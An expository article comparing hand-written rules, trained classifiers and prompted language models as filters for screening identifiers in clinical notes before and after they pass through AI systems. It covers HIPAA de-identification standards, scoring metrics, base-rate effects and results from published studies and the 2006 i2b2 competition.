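# Hand-written rules and learned classifiers for screening AI inputs and outputs: evidence from medical de-identification

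## What screening filters do and how they are scored

A guardrail is a filter outside a language model that checks the text going into the model or coming out of it. Suppose a doctor pastes a discharge note into a hospital's chatbot and asks for a short summary. One filter scans the note before it reaches the model, looking for details that could identify the patient, such as a name, an admission date or a record number. Another filter scans the model's summary. It might look for identifiers that the first filter missed, or for drug advice that the hospital does not want a chatbot to give. Because both filters sit outside the model, the hospital can tighten or replace them without changing the model.

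A filter that finds something can block the whole message, mask the offending words and pass on the rest, or flag the message for a person to review. The effect of a mistake depends on which action the filter takes. Wrongly blocking a note leaves the doctor with no summary, while wrongly masking a word leaves a gap in one sentence. A flag takes up a reviewer's time and prevents nothing unless the system holds the message until the reviewer has looked. Some tools combine these actions. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, describes DeidSharp, an open-source toolkit for hospital notes that masks every stretch of text any of its detectors reports. If a detector fails, DeidSharp returns nothing, so that a crash is not mistaken for a note without identifiers. A last check blocks any output that still contains an identifier from the patient's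 existing record, but Burkin's tests never exercised this check because they had no such records.

Hospitals faced the screening problem long before chatbots. Researchers want to use clinical notes, which are full of names and dates. De-identification means finding such identifying details and removing or replacing them. People do this slowly and miss many of the details. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) cites an average of 87 seconds per note for manual work, and *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) reports that a single human reader finds 81% of identifiers. So hospitals turned to software, some built from hand-written patterns and some trained on labelled examples. Researchers have been scoring both kinds against human-checked notes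 ever since.

### What US law asks for

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) sets the target for de-identification. The rule covers protected health information (PHI), which is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably do so. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a name in a phone book is not PHI, but the same name beside a note of treatment at a clinic is. The rule allows two ways to de-identify a record.

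Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier: names; places smaller than a state; dates more specific than a year, along with ages over 89; telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses; social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; web and IP addresses; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must remove these identifiers for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

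Applying the list of identifiers is mechanical for a database column labelled "telephone" but harder for free text. HHS requires a listed identifier to be removed from either one if a reader could recognise it as an identifier. But "5/97" in a note may be a date or a ratio. An unexplained "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes can stay, because nobody can tell whether it is the patient's home or the site of a car accident. A remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university must be removed, even though it contains no name or number.

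Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training judges the risk of identification instead of working from a fixed list. The expert must find that risk "very small", given what the likely recipient could combine with the data, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on who holds the data, and it notes that some experts put an expiry date on their findings. It also says that data de-identified by either method keep some risk of identification. Safe Harbor lists what a filter should look for but sets no permitted miss rate, whereas an expert can weigh a filter's measured miss rate against the data's other protections.

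### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A filter can leave a patient's name in the text, or it can remove a word that identified nobody. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, treat the first error as a potential privacy violation and the second as a loss of usefulness, as does most of the field. Ranking the first as worse makes sense for a hospital sharing notes with outsiders, but it can hide how serious the second can be. When Palacios and colleagues ran a general-purpose name-finder combined with some patterns on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, it raised 7,832 false alarms because it mistook medications, diagnoses and body parts for names. If a doctor's chatbot receives a note with the drug masked, its summary may be useless or, worse, may read well but omit the treatment.

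The two errors often come from the same word. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Johnson", which can be a patient's name or part of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. A filter that treats every "Johnson" the same way will either delete part of the diagnosis or reveal the patient's name.

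Some misses are also more serious than others. Meystre and colleagues argue that a filter should never miss a name but could probably be allowed to miss the occasional city, and they want a separate standard for each type of identifier. A miss also doesn't always expose someone. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* treats the risk as the product of three probabilities: that the software leaks an identifier, that an attacker recognises the leak, and that the attacker can get at the text. The second and third may be close to zero in a locked-down research environment where realistic fake identifiers (surrogates) hide the real ones that remain. A prompt sent to an outside chatbot company has neither protection by default, so privacy depends more on the filter.

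### Recall, precision and the F-scores

To score a detector, researchers compare its marks with a gold standard, a set of notes in which people have marked the right answers. Each marked stretch of text, such as a full name or a date, is a span. A true positive (TP) is an identifier the detector marked, a false negative (FN) is one it missed, and a false positive (FP) is a mark on something harmless. From these counts come the two main measures:

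Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of identifiers that the detector catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that masks every word has perfect recall but very low precision, while one that masks only a single obvious phone number has perfect precision but very low recall. Either measure alone is therefore of little use for judging a detector.

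Researchers who want a single figure usually combine them in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how heavily recall counts. With β = 1 the formula gives F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. With β = 2 it gives F2, or 5PR / (4P + R), which favours recall. The choice of β can change how two systems compare. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* reports a system with 98% recall and 62% precision. Its F1 is 76% and its F2 works out at about 88%. It reaches 98% under F10, which its developers preferred because their ethics board put recall first. A system with the two figures swapped, which caught 62% of identifiers at 98% precision, would have the same F1 but an F2 of about 67%.

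In *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art in Automatic De-identification*, Uzuner, Luo and Szolovits (2007), who organised an early competition, agreed that recall matters more than precision but weighted the two equally because nobody had established how much more. In *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents*, Ferrández, South and colleagues (2012) used F2, which gives recall more weight. They aimed for 95% recall and 80% precision on patient names and social security numbers, and 85% recall and 70% precision on everything else. These targets were a judgement, and they describe what counts as acceptable as controversial.

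Plain accuracy, the share of all words that a detector labels correctly, is nearly useless here. In the records that Uzuner and colleagues assembled, about 28,000 of 472,000 words belonged to identifiers, so a program that never marked anything would be 94% accurate. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) found the same problem on one set of intensive-care notes, where every model it tested had accuracy in the high nineties but precision and recall varied widely.

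The false-positive rate, which Neamatullah and colleagues call fallout, is a more useful companion measure. It is the share of harmless words that the detector wrongly marks. Their rule-based tool, MIT deid, had a recall of 96.7%, a precision of 74.9% and a fallout of about 0.2% on the nursing notes its developers had tuned it on. A vendor could truthfully report either that a quarter of the tool's alarms were wrong or that it wrongly marked only about one harmless word in five hundred.

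### How much of an identifier counts as caught

None of these formulas defines "caught". Suppose a note reads "John Smith" and the detector masks only "John". Under exact matching, this is a miss because the detector's marks must begin and end where the gold standard's do. Under partial matching, it is a success because any overlap counts, even a single character. A fully contained match requires the detector to cover the whole identifier but allows it to cover extra text. That rule seems the closest to what a patient would care about.

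Exact matching can penalize a detector for harmless errors. Uzuner and colleagues give the example of "08/97". A year is not an identifier under HIPAA, so the gold standard marks only "08", and a program that masks the whole date is scored as wrong. Partial matching can be too lenient, since it can count a name as found even when the detector leaves the surname visible.

Ferrández and colleagues scored five tools under all three scoring rules on the same 225 documents from the US veterans' health service. HMS Scrubber, MeDS and MIT deid use hand-written rules. MIST and HIDE were trained on labelled discharge summaries from another hospital system.

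| Recall of each tool | Exact match | Fully contained match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber (rules) | 2% | 34% | 65% |
| MeDS (rules) | 21% | 32% | 78% |
| MIT deid (rules) | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| MIST (trained) | 25% | 28% | 46% |
| HIDE (trained) | 27% | 30% | 49% |

Each column has a different winner. The trained tools lead under exact matching and the rule-based tools lead by a wide margin under partial matching, though no tool's output changed between the columns. MIT deid scores zero under exact matching partly because of a trivial mismatch, since the rule-based tools often included a "Dr." or a delimiter that the gold standard left out.

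Counting characters instead of spans can also reverse a ranking. On a set of discharge summaries, Burkin found that Philter, an older rule-based tool, detected at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers, against 95.3% for the most thorough version of DeidSharp. But because Philter missed parts of some identifiers, it covered only 83.3% of the identifiers' characters, compared with 97.1% for DeidSharp.

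Other scoring choices also change the results. MeDS's partial-match recall on the veterans' documents falls from 78% to 60% if it must also name the right type of identifier. Naming the type matters for later analysis but hardly at all for privacy. Studies differ in what they include in the gold standard. HIPAA does not require the removal of doctors' names, but Uzuner and colleagues included them because many institutions think the names help to identify patients. Neamatullah and colleagues counted a year on its own as something to remove, while Burkin counts masking one as a false alarm.

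The gold standard can also be wrong. The language models that Palacios and colleagues tested masked 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and all of them counted as false alarms. An expert reviewed 49 instances from the notes where models and annotators disagreed most, and found that every one was a real identifier, typically a local abbreviation for a hospital or the name of a building. The sample was not random, so it does not show that all 414 were real, but it suggests that some published precision figures are too low. It also suggests that some recall figures are too high, because they leave out identifiers that both the annotators and the detector missed.

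For these reasons, a recall of 97% in one paper and 92% in another is not evidence that the first tool is better. A fair comparison needs the same notes, the same gold standard and the same matching rule.

### From one identifier to a whole note

The strictest way to score a detector is by the share of documents in which it catches every identifier. This share can be low even when recall per identifier is high. Suppose a note holds 20 identifiers and the detector catches each one independently with probability 0.99. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so nearly one note in five still contains an identifier. At 95% recall, about 36% of notes come out clean. To get 99% of notes clean, the detector could miss only about one identifier in 2,000.

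Twenty identifiers per record is realistic. The 889 records in the competition that Uzuner and colleagues ran contained 19,498 identifiers, about 22 each. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* describes the data from a later competition, which had 28,867 identifiers in 1,304 records, again about 22 each, under a broader definition that included professions and all ages. Those records belonged to only 296 patients, so each patient averaged close to 100 identifiers spread over several notes. On the same assumption of independence, a detector with 99% recall would find every identifier in a patient's file about 38% of the time.

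This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that misses are independent. A detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail each time the surname appears, so its misses are concentrated in a few notes and more of the others have none. Meldau and colleagues' study of side-effect reports shows some of this. Their trained detector missed 24 of 179 name words, spread across 13 of the 71 reports that contained a name. That gives 87% recall by word and 82% by report. A reviewer judged that one of the 13 leaks identified a person directly and two more could do so in combination with other details, while the other ten, mostly stray initials and fragments, would not. The whole-note figure is therefore a harsh measure, and a hospital should probably read it together with a review of what leaked.

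### When the target is rare

Discharge summaries contain many identifiers, but harmful messages are likely to be a small fraction of a chatbot's traffic. This rarity lowers a filter's precision, just as longer notes lower the clean-note rate. If 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so about 9% of its roughly 1,095 alarms are correct.

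In general, if a share s of messages is harmful, precision follows from the other two rates:

Precision = recall × s / (recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s))

The filter in the example is reasonably accurate, but its precision depends on how common harmful messages are. If 1% of messages were harmful, about 91% of its alarms would be right. On a benchmark in which half the messages are harmful, its precision would be 99.9%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore almost useless for predicting how many false alarms a filter will raise in service. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, at least while the messages resemble those in the test.

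The side-effect reports show the same effect in practice. Only 71 of the 5,042 reports in the test contained a name. The detector of Meldau and colleagues wrongly marked just 0.05% of harmless words, but 127 of its 282 alarms were false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the filter does after an alarm. Here it masked single words, 97% of the reports were unchanged, and about one report in 160 lost something of clinical interest. If it had blocked every report that raised an alarm, it would have blocked more reports without a name than with one.

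A single score therefore cannot show whether a hospital or an AI company should write rules, train a classifier on labelled examples, instruct a general language model in what to look for, or combine these methods. The right choice depends on the content being screened for and on conditions such as how rare that content is, how much the screened text differs from the text used to build the detector, and whether missed content or false alarms do more harm.

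## How rules, trained detectors and prompted language models decide

An invented line from a nursing note reads: "Mr. Huntington, 92 yo, has Huntington's disease; reach daughter at work, x4471." Under Safe Harbor, a filter should mask the surname, the age (because it is over 89) and the daughter's telephone extension, but leave "Huntington's disease" unmasked. *A de-identifier for medical discharge summaries* (Uzuner, Sibanda and colleagues, 2008) uses this surname as an example because, like "Johnson" in Stevens-Johnson syndrome, it is also part of a diagnosis.

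How a detector tells the patient from the disease depends on its design, and so do the mistakes to expect from it.

### Rules: MIT's deid

MIT deid, the program that Neamatullah and colleagues published in 2008, reads a note line by line and compares each word with four types of word list:

- known identifiers, such as the names of the hospital's own patients and staff;
- possible identifiers, such as first names and surnames from the US census, hospitals and towns;
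- indicators, which are words that often stand next to an identifier, such as "Mr.", "daughter", "Street" or "years old";
- harmless words, taken from a spell-checker's English word list and from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies.

deid finds numbers with regular expressions, which are formulas for the shape of a piece of text, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. It treats that shape as a telephone number unless a term such as "Tidal Volume" comes just before it, because the number is then probably a measurement. For ages, it looks for a number from 90 to 125, in digits or words, with an indicator such as "yo" beside it, so it would mask the 92 in the example. The extension "x4471" is harder to catch, because someone must have thought to write a pattern for a bare "x" followed by four digits.

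deid looks for names in four steps. First, it removes any word that matches the name of a known patient or staff member. Second, it checks the remaining words against the census lists. If a listed name is not also an English word or a medical term, deid removes it wherever it appears. Otherwise, deid treats the name as ambiguous and removes it only when it fits a pattern, such as a first name followed by a surname. Third, deid checks the words next to indicators such as "Mr." and next to names it has already found. This step can catch a misspelled name that is on no list, because an uncommon word after "Mr." is probably a name. Finally, deid scans the whole note again for every name it has found, including names from the same patient's earlier notes. If Monday's note mentions "son David", deid can then remove "David" from Tuesday's note even when the word "son" is missing.

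"Huntington" can be a surname or part of a medical term, and the "Mr." shows that here it is a surname. The final scan then looks for the same word elsewhere in the note, to protect patients whose names recur. It would probably mask the disease as well, leaving "[Name]'s disease" and obscuring the diagnosis.

The deid program had a recall of 96.7% on 2,434 nursing notes, higher than the 81% average for clinicians working alone. Individual clinicians' recall ranged from 63% to 94%, and their precision averaged 98%, compared with 75% for deid. The recall comparison favors deid because Neamatullah and colleagues had tuned it on these notes and given it the names of the patients, the staff and the local towns and hospitals.

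They also tested it on 1,836 new notes, this time without the patient and staff names. Fourteen reviewers searched scrubbed notes for anything left behind and found about 27 misses per 100,000 words. Nobody counted all the identifiers in these notes, so recall has to be estimated from the tuning notes, which had about 474 identifiers per 100,000 words before the researchers added extra ones. That gives 1 − 27/474, or 94.3%. (The article gives the total number of misses as 90 in one place and 78 in another, but recall is about 94% either way.) Each reviewer had a separate batch, so the estimate depends on how thorough they were. If they found leaks only as reliably as the average clinician had found identifiers, the true recall would be nearer 93%.

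About 38% of the false alarms on the tuning notes were numbers, mostly physiological measurements. Many others were misspellings. When a nurse typed "hass" for "has", deid flagged it as a name. The developers tried adding a spell-checker to an early version, but it found few extra identifiers and raised many more false alarms.

### Keeping only what is known to be safe

deid keeps every word that it has no reason to remove. Some scrubbers reverse this default and remove every word that they have no reason to keep. Neamatullah and colleagues describe two such programs by Jules Berman, both written for pathology reports. The first keeps only UMLS terms and very common words such as prepositions, and replaces everything else with asterisks. As Berman himself pointed out, this blocks so much that the text is hard to read. His second program keeps only pairs of adjacent words that appear on a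 list of about 200,000 approved pairs. Its output is more readable but still loses a good deal of useful text.

A list of word pairs could include "Huntington's disease" and leave out "Mr. Huntington", a distinction that a list of single words cannot make. A single-word list also fails when a person's name is an ordinary word. In "Consult Dr. Test", an example from Uzuner and colleagues, a list of safe words would let the doctor's name through.

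Philter, which Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues built at the University of California, San Francisco, and described in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020), combines a safe list with rules like those in deid. It first splits the note into words and applies 133 patterns for phrases that are almost certainly harmless, such as a drug dose. Another 171 patterns pick out likely identifiers, such as email addresses and words after a salutation. A statistical program then labels each word's part of speech, which helps distinguish the adjective in "White fluid" from the proper noun in "John White". Philter marks a word as an identifier if it is on a list of names and the program has labelled it a proper noun. It checks most of the remaining undecided words against a safe list of about 195,000 medical and common English words. Finally, it keeps only the words that some step has marked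 as safe.

An odd string such as "x4471" isn't on any safe list, so Philter would mask it even without a rule about extensions. It would skip the safe-list check only if the part-of-speech program labeled it a number. Philter would also probably mask "Huntington" in the name of the disease, unless one of the 133 early patterns covers the phrase. Earlier steps take priority, so their order affects what Philter masks.

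The weak point is the overlap between names and other words. Norgeot and colleagues found 16,095 names in US census and social security data that were also medical terms or common English words. They deleted 855 entries, such as "knee" and "child", from their list of names because these caused the most false alarms. The part-of-speech program still often mislabelled capitalised words at the start of sentences as proper nouns. On 2,000 test notes from their own hospital system, Philter had a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 78%.

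### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. Its developers usually turn these marks into one tag per word: B for the first word of an identifier, I for each later word inside it, and O for a word outside any identifier. "Anna Huntington called" becomes B-NAME, I-NAME, O. In the example line, the first "Huntington" is tagged B-NAME and the second is tagged O. The detector then predicts these tags for notes it has not seen.

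Stat De-id, the detector that Uzuner and colleagues built, describes each word with thousands of yes-or-no features. They cover the word itself, its length, whether it has a capital letter, a digit or a hyphen, its part of speech, the two words on either side, the heading of the section, and whether the word is in a dictionary of names, places, hospitals or medical terms. Other features come from a grammar parser. "Hatfield" has the same grammatical link to "lives" in "She lives in Hatfield" and "She lives by herself in Hatfield", even though the nearby words differ. The dictionaries are one source of evidence among many, and a weak one on their own. On 889 discharge summaries, a version of Stat De-id with only the dictionary features had an F1 of 7%, compared with 73% for a version with only the grammatical links.

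Stat De-id decides about each word separately. A conditional random field, the other common method of the time, scores the tags of a whole sentence together. For a sentence x and a possible sequence of tags y, the score is

S(y, x) = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ fₖ(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ, x, i)

Here i runs over the words and k over the features. Each fₖ is 1 if a particular feature is present and 0 if it is not. An example is "the previous word is 'Mr.' and this word's tag is B-NAME". The weight wₖ sets how much that feature counts. Because a feature can look at the previous tag as well as the current one, the model can learn that I-NAME never comes straight after O. The probability of a sequence of tags is

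P(y | x) = exp(S(y, x)) / Σ exp(S(y′, x))

where the sum runs over every possible sequence y′. Training adjusts the weights so that the human annotators' tags become as probable as possible.

Some invented weights show how this separates the two Huntingtons. Suppose a capital letter adds 1 to a word's score as a name, a place on the surname list adds 1, and a preceding "Mr." adds 3. A match in a medical dictionary adds 1 to the score as ordinary text, and a following "disease" adds 4. The extension gets 1 as a telephone number because it contains digits, and 2 as ordinary text because most numbers in the training notes were measurements. If we set the neighbouring tags aside, the probabilities are:

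| Word | Score as identifier | Score as ordinary text | Probability of identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington (after "Mr.") | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Huntington's (before "disease") | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| x4471 | 1 | 2 | 27% |

The developer then chooses a threshold, and the detector masks every word whose probability is above it. A threshold of 50% masks the surname but leaves the extension readable. At 20% the detector also masks the extension, and at 4% it masks the disease as well. Lowering the threshold can only add masks, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. People who write rules make the same trade-off with each entry they add to a list.

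The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, masking a word with probability p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

A hospital that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 10%. If it considers a miss thirty times as bad, it should set the threshold at about 3%, but then the name of the disease would be removed too. This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about 27 of every 100 words that score 27%, as the extension did, are identifiers. The probabilities may be inaccurate on text unlike the training notes.

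Uzuner and colleagues gave a conditional random field, which scores whole sentences, the same features as Stat De-id. On 90 real discharge summaries, its F1 was 88%, against 97% for Stat De-id. They attributed the difference to the short, broken sentences of clinical notes, in which nearby words carry most of the information. They tested only one implementation, though, and Norgeot and colleagues describe conditional random fields as the traditional choice for statistical de-identification.

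In both methods, people decide which features the detector can use. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, removed most of the need to choose features by hand. A transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly updates the list using the other words in the passage, which can be much more than two words away. After these updates, the numbers for "Huntington" beside "disease" differ from those for "Huntington" after "Mr.", even though nobody wrote a feature for either case. Developers first train the network on large amounts of unlabelled text, which teaches it general patterns of language, and then on a smaller set of labelled notes. Much as in the earlier methods, the network then produces a score for each tag and a probability that developers can compare with a threshold.

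In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer called DeBERTa v3 to predict B, I and O tags in this way. It has 184 million weights, small enough to run on an ordinary workstation inside a hospital. On 1,381 varied notes from Stanford, it had 88% recall and 89% precision.

### Prompted detectors

A prompted detector is a general language model that receives the note and written instructions about what to find. It needs no training on labelled notes, but its developers still need labelled notes to check it.

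Palacios and colleagues tested three prompts. The shortest tells the model to return the note unchanged except for a placeholder in place of each identifier. It lists the 18 Safe Harbor categories and gives worked examples, such as changing "Shelby Smith is a 3yo F" to "[NAME] is a 3yo F". The second prompt adds types of identifier that the first had missed at that hospital, including pager numbers, building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. The third also lists things to leave alone, such as clock times, drug doses and ages under 90, with a wrong and a right version of each. It ends with an instruction to mask anything that is truly ambiguous and could identify someone.

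Posada and colleagues used a different format, in which the prompt defines each type of identifier and what to exclude from it. For a pager, for instance, the model should report the number "12019" but not the label "Pgr". The model returns a list in JSON, a standard data format that other programs can read, with the exact text of each identifier, its type and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

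A model that rewrites the whole note can change or drop other text. One of the eight models that Palacios and colleagues tested often cut its output short, and they counted any output less than half as long as the note as a complete failure. A list avoids this problem, but a program must then find each item in the original note. The list in *SHIELD* gives an item's words without their position. If it contains the surname "Huntington", a program that masks every match will also hide the name of the disease, even though the model listed only the surname. The model writes its confidence figures as part of its answer, so they are not probabilities like those in the table above. A developer who wants to use them as a threshold should first check them against labelled notes.

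A prompt based on Safe Harbor would probably be enough for the example line, because the model can infer from "reach daughter at work" that "x4471" is a telephone extension. Palacios and colleagues found evidence of this advantage when they compared language models with TiDE, a Stanford tool that combines a trained name-finder with patterns. Without its usual list of each patient's details, TiDE found 48% of telephone numbers, while the four best language models averaged about 97%. Many of the numbers TiDE missed were pager codes and internal extensions in no standard format.

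A prompted detector combines a hand-written policy with judgement that the model learned in training. Anyone at the hospital can read the instruction to mask building names and change it in a minute, much as they could edit one of deid's word lists. But the prompt does not contain a test for what counts as a building name. That depends on the model's learned judgement, which nobody can inspect by reading the prompt.

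This flexibility has drawbacks that a small detector avoids. Many hospitals restrict sending patient data to outside services, so a filter that keeps identifiers from an outside chatbot cannot rely on an outside model without an agreement covering the data. Prompted models can also be expensive. Posada and colleagues estimated that running all of Stanford's clinical text through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost about $694,000. They instead had Gemini label about 13,000 notes and trained DeBERTa, a smaller model, on those labels. Its average recall across types of identifier was 81%, compared with 90% for Gemini.

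### What the designs predict

Rules should do best when identifiers have a fixed format or when someone can list them. For example, deid found all 53 telephone numbers in its tuning notes. It is also easy to write a rule that applies a legal cut-off exactly, such as masking ages of 90 and over. A trained detector has to infer the cut-off from examples, and the 2,434 tuning notes contained only four ages over 89.

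Rules miss forms that their writers did not foresee. Meystre and colleagues give the examples of a date written "12.20.2001" and "Cal" for California. Neamatullah and colleagues measured how much deid depends on its lists by removing those of local patients, staff, towns and hospitals. Overall recall fell from 96.7% to 83.4%. Recall for the full names of patients, relatives and staff stayed above 97%, because words such as "Mr.", "Dr." and "daughter" still marked them as names, but recall for locations fell from 97% to 37%. Staff often wrote a hospital's name as an acronym, such as "GH" for General Hospital, which cannot be told from a medical abbreviation by its form alone.

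Trained detectors should cope better with unlisted names and with words that have two meanings, provided the surrounding text resembles their training examples. Uzuner and colleagues tested this on 48 discharge summaries whose identifiers had already been removed, filling the gaps with substitutes. In one version, many people, places and hospitals had the names of diseases, tests or treatments. In another, the names were random letters, as in "O. Ymfgi". Stat De-id found 92% of the ambiguous names and 96% of the random ones, while a dictionary-and-rules program by Margaret Douglass found 30% and 11%. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since Stat De-id trained on nine-tenths of the same summaries each time and nobody had adapted the rules to them. But the designs predict a gap in this direction, because a trained detector can still use context, such as "was admitted" after a patient's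 name, when the name is on no list.

The same study shows how a trained system can fail when it has few examples. Its 90 real summaries contained only 32 telephone numbers, and Stat De-id labelled 11 of them as ordinary text. One was "234-907-1924", in brackets after a doctor's name, which a simple pattern would have caught. Posada and colleagues report that two transformers trained on Stanford radiology reports, which contained no web or email addresses, recognised none of the 82 such addresses in the *SHIELD* notes. deid looks for "@" and "www.", so it needs no examples. Meystre and colleagues found that almost all the trained systems they reviewed also used some pattern matching, either as a source of features or to catch regular items such as telephone numbers.

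Meystre and colleagues estimate that experts need months to write a good set of rules, which may suit only one hospital's notes. Trained detectors need a large set of labelled notes instead. Labelling is also a lot of work, but people often consider it easier than writing rules, and hospitals can share the labelled notes.

How well a prompted detector works probably depends on how well its instructions describe what the hospital wants to hide. Palacios and colleagues argue that the main limit is the instructions, not the models' ability. In their test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the shortest prompt missed 61 identifiers that only local knowledge would reveal, mostly abbreviations for hospitals and names of buildings. After they described these types in the prompt, it caught 48 of the 61. They wrote the additions after studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes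 could be smaller.

The argument also covers only those 61 misses, which were 29% of the model's 211. The other 150 were almost all dates, names and other identifiers that the shortest prompt already asked for, so an incomplete policy cannot explain them. Posada and colleagues' prompt gives detailed instructions for marking an address, yet none of the four language models they tested matched more than 66% of the locations. Much of the shortfall seems to be disagreement about where an address begins and ends, because the best models found 90% of locations when the researchers counted small pieces of text instead of whole spans.

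### Repeatable, correct and explainable

People often prefer rules because they are deterministic, so the same text always produces the same output. A developer can also trace each mask to the rule that caused it. Neither property makes the output correct. For example, nurses write "PERL, MAE" to record that a patient's pupils are equal and react to light and that the patient moves all extremities. Both abbreviations are also possible names, and the comma makes them look like a surname followed by a first name, so deid masks this clinical information every time.

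Norgeot and colleagues' experience with Philter only partly supports their argument that rules are inherently predictable, so that developers can anticipate failures. They developed Philter on 2,500 notes, 500 at a time, changing patterns and lists as new errors appeared. In the final test, it still masked only three words of one patient's six-word name each time the name appeared. This failure was easy to explain and almost trivial to fix, but they discovered it only through the test.

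Trained detectors also normally give the same output for the same input, as long as their weights and software stay the same. They differ in how much a person can learn about a decision. A developer can list the features that most affected the result of a simple weighted sum, like the one in the table, but can't read such a list from DeBERTa's 184 million weights.

Prompted detectors are less repeatable. Palacios and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but they warn that this does not guarantee identical outputs from a cloud model. Rounding can differ between machines, and one changed word early in a long answer can alter everything after it. The variation was small for a single pass by Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose F1 ranged from 90.5% to 91.0% over five runs on ten notes. A provider can also update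 a model without changing its name, which could matter more than variation between runs over months of use. A hospital can ask the model why it masked a word, but the model generates its explanation as new text, which may not reflect how it made the decision.

These differences also affect repairs. A developer who adds a pattern for "12.20.2001" can rerun deid on old notes and see exactly which masks changed. A trained detector has to be retrained with new examples, which may change its decisions on unrelated words. A prompt is easier to edit, but an edit can have equally wide effects. When Palacios and colleagues added the local identifiers to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5% while its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Some of the new false alarms were real identifiers missing from the gold standard, but the model also masked more clock times, doses and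 laboratory values, which the new instructions did not mention. The same addition lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 percentage points.

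## What the de-identification competitions found

Developers of a de-identifier usually choose their own test notes and scoring rules. In a shared task, the organisers choose both. They give every team the same labelled notes to build on, hold back a second set, and score every team on it in the same way.

The first de-identification competition for clinical notes faced a circular problem. Uzuner and colleagues explain that nobody can build a good de-identifier without records, and hospitals can't readily release records until someone has de-identified them. The organisers found the real identifiers, with people checking every record, and replaced them with surrogates. Most later competitions did the same. But fake names change how hard the task is, more for some detectors than for others.

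### 2006: sixteen runs on discharge summaries

The US research project i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran the first competition on 889 discharge summaries from Partners Healthcare, a hospital group. An automatic system marked the identifiers, and three people then checked each record in turn. Teams built their systems on 669 of the records, and the organisers scored them on the other 220. The summaries contained only six of HIPAA's types of identifier, so the organisers added doctors and hospitals to make eight.

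Seven teams submitted sixteen runs, each the output of one version of a system. The best runs had an F1 above 98%, counted word by word. The table shows where each team's runs ranked by F1.

| Team | How it used rules | Places among the 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wellner | Trained detector with patterns among its features | 1, 5, 7 |
| Szarvas | Trained detector with patterns among its features | 2, 3, 4 |
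| Aramaki | Trained detector with patterns among its features | 6 |
| Hara | Rules for phone numbers, dates and ID numbers, trained detector for the rest | 8, 10, 11 |
| Wrenn | Team gave no description | 9, 12, 14 |
| Guo | Trained detector, one run without patterns and one with them | 13 (without), 15 (with) |
| Guillen | Rules only | 16 |

Uzuner and colleagues used these results to rank four kinds of system. Trained detectors that used patterns as features came first, followed by systems that used rules for some types of identifier and a trained detector for others. Trained detectors without patterns came third, and rules alone came last.

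The top two systems may have done better because they used date patterns as features rather than as standalone rules. A string such as "9/10" is sometimes a date and sometimes a measurement, and a rule based only on the string's shape treats both the same way. When the pattern is a feature, the detector weighs a match along with the surrounding words.

The order is weak evidence, though, because each of the last three positions depends on a single team. Teams differed in their learning method, their features and presumably the hours they put in, so a gap between two teams may have nothing to do with rules. Hara's three runs, for example, differed mainly in a step that first classified each sentence by the identifiers it contained. The run without this step came eighth and the two with it came tenth and eleventh, so part of Hara's deficit came from a choice that had little to do with dividing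 the work between rules and a trained detector.

Comparisons between runs by the same team are more informative, and their results are mixed. Wellner's team entered one run with fairly generic features and another with added dictionaries, cue words such as "Medical center", and patterns for phone numbers, hospitals and locations. The additions moved the system from fifth place to first, raising recall but lowering precision somewhat. For example, the detector learned that an acronym containing "H" often stands for a hospital, so it wrongly marked "BPH", an abbreviation for an enlarged prostate.

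Guo's team made a similar change and did worse. Its second run added patterns, dictionaries, cue words, the output of a name-finder built for news articles, and rules that labelled the names it found as patients or doctors. That run finished two places below the plainer one. Both teams changed more than one thing, so neither result isolates the effect of patterns, but Guo's is a direct exception to the organisers' ordering.

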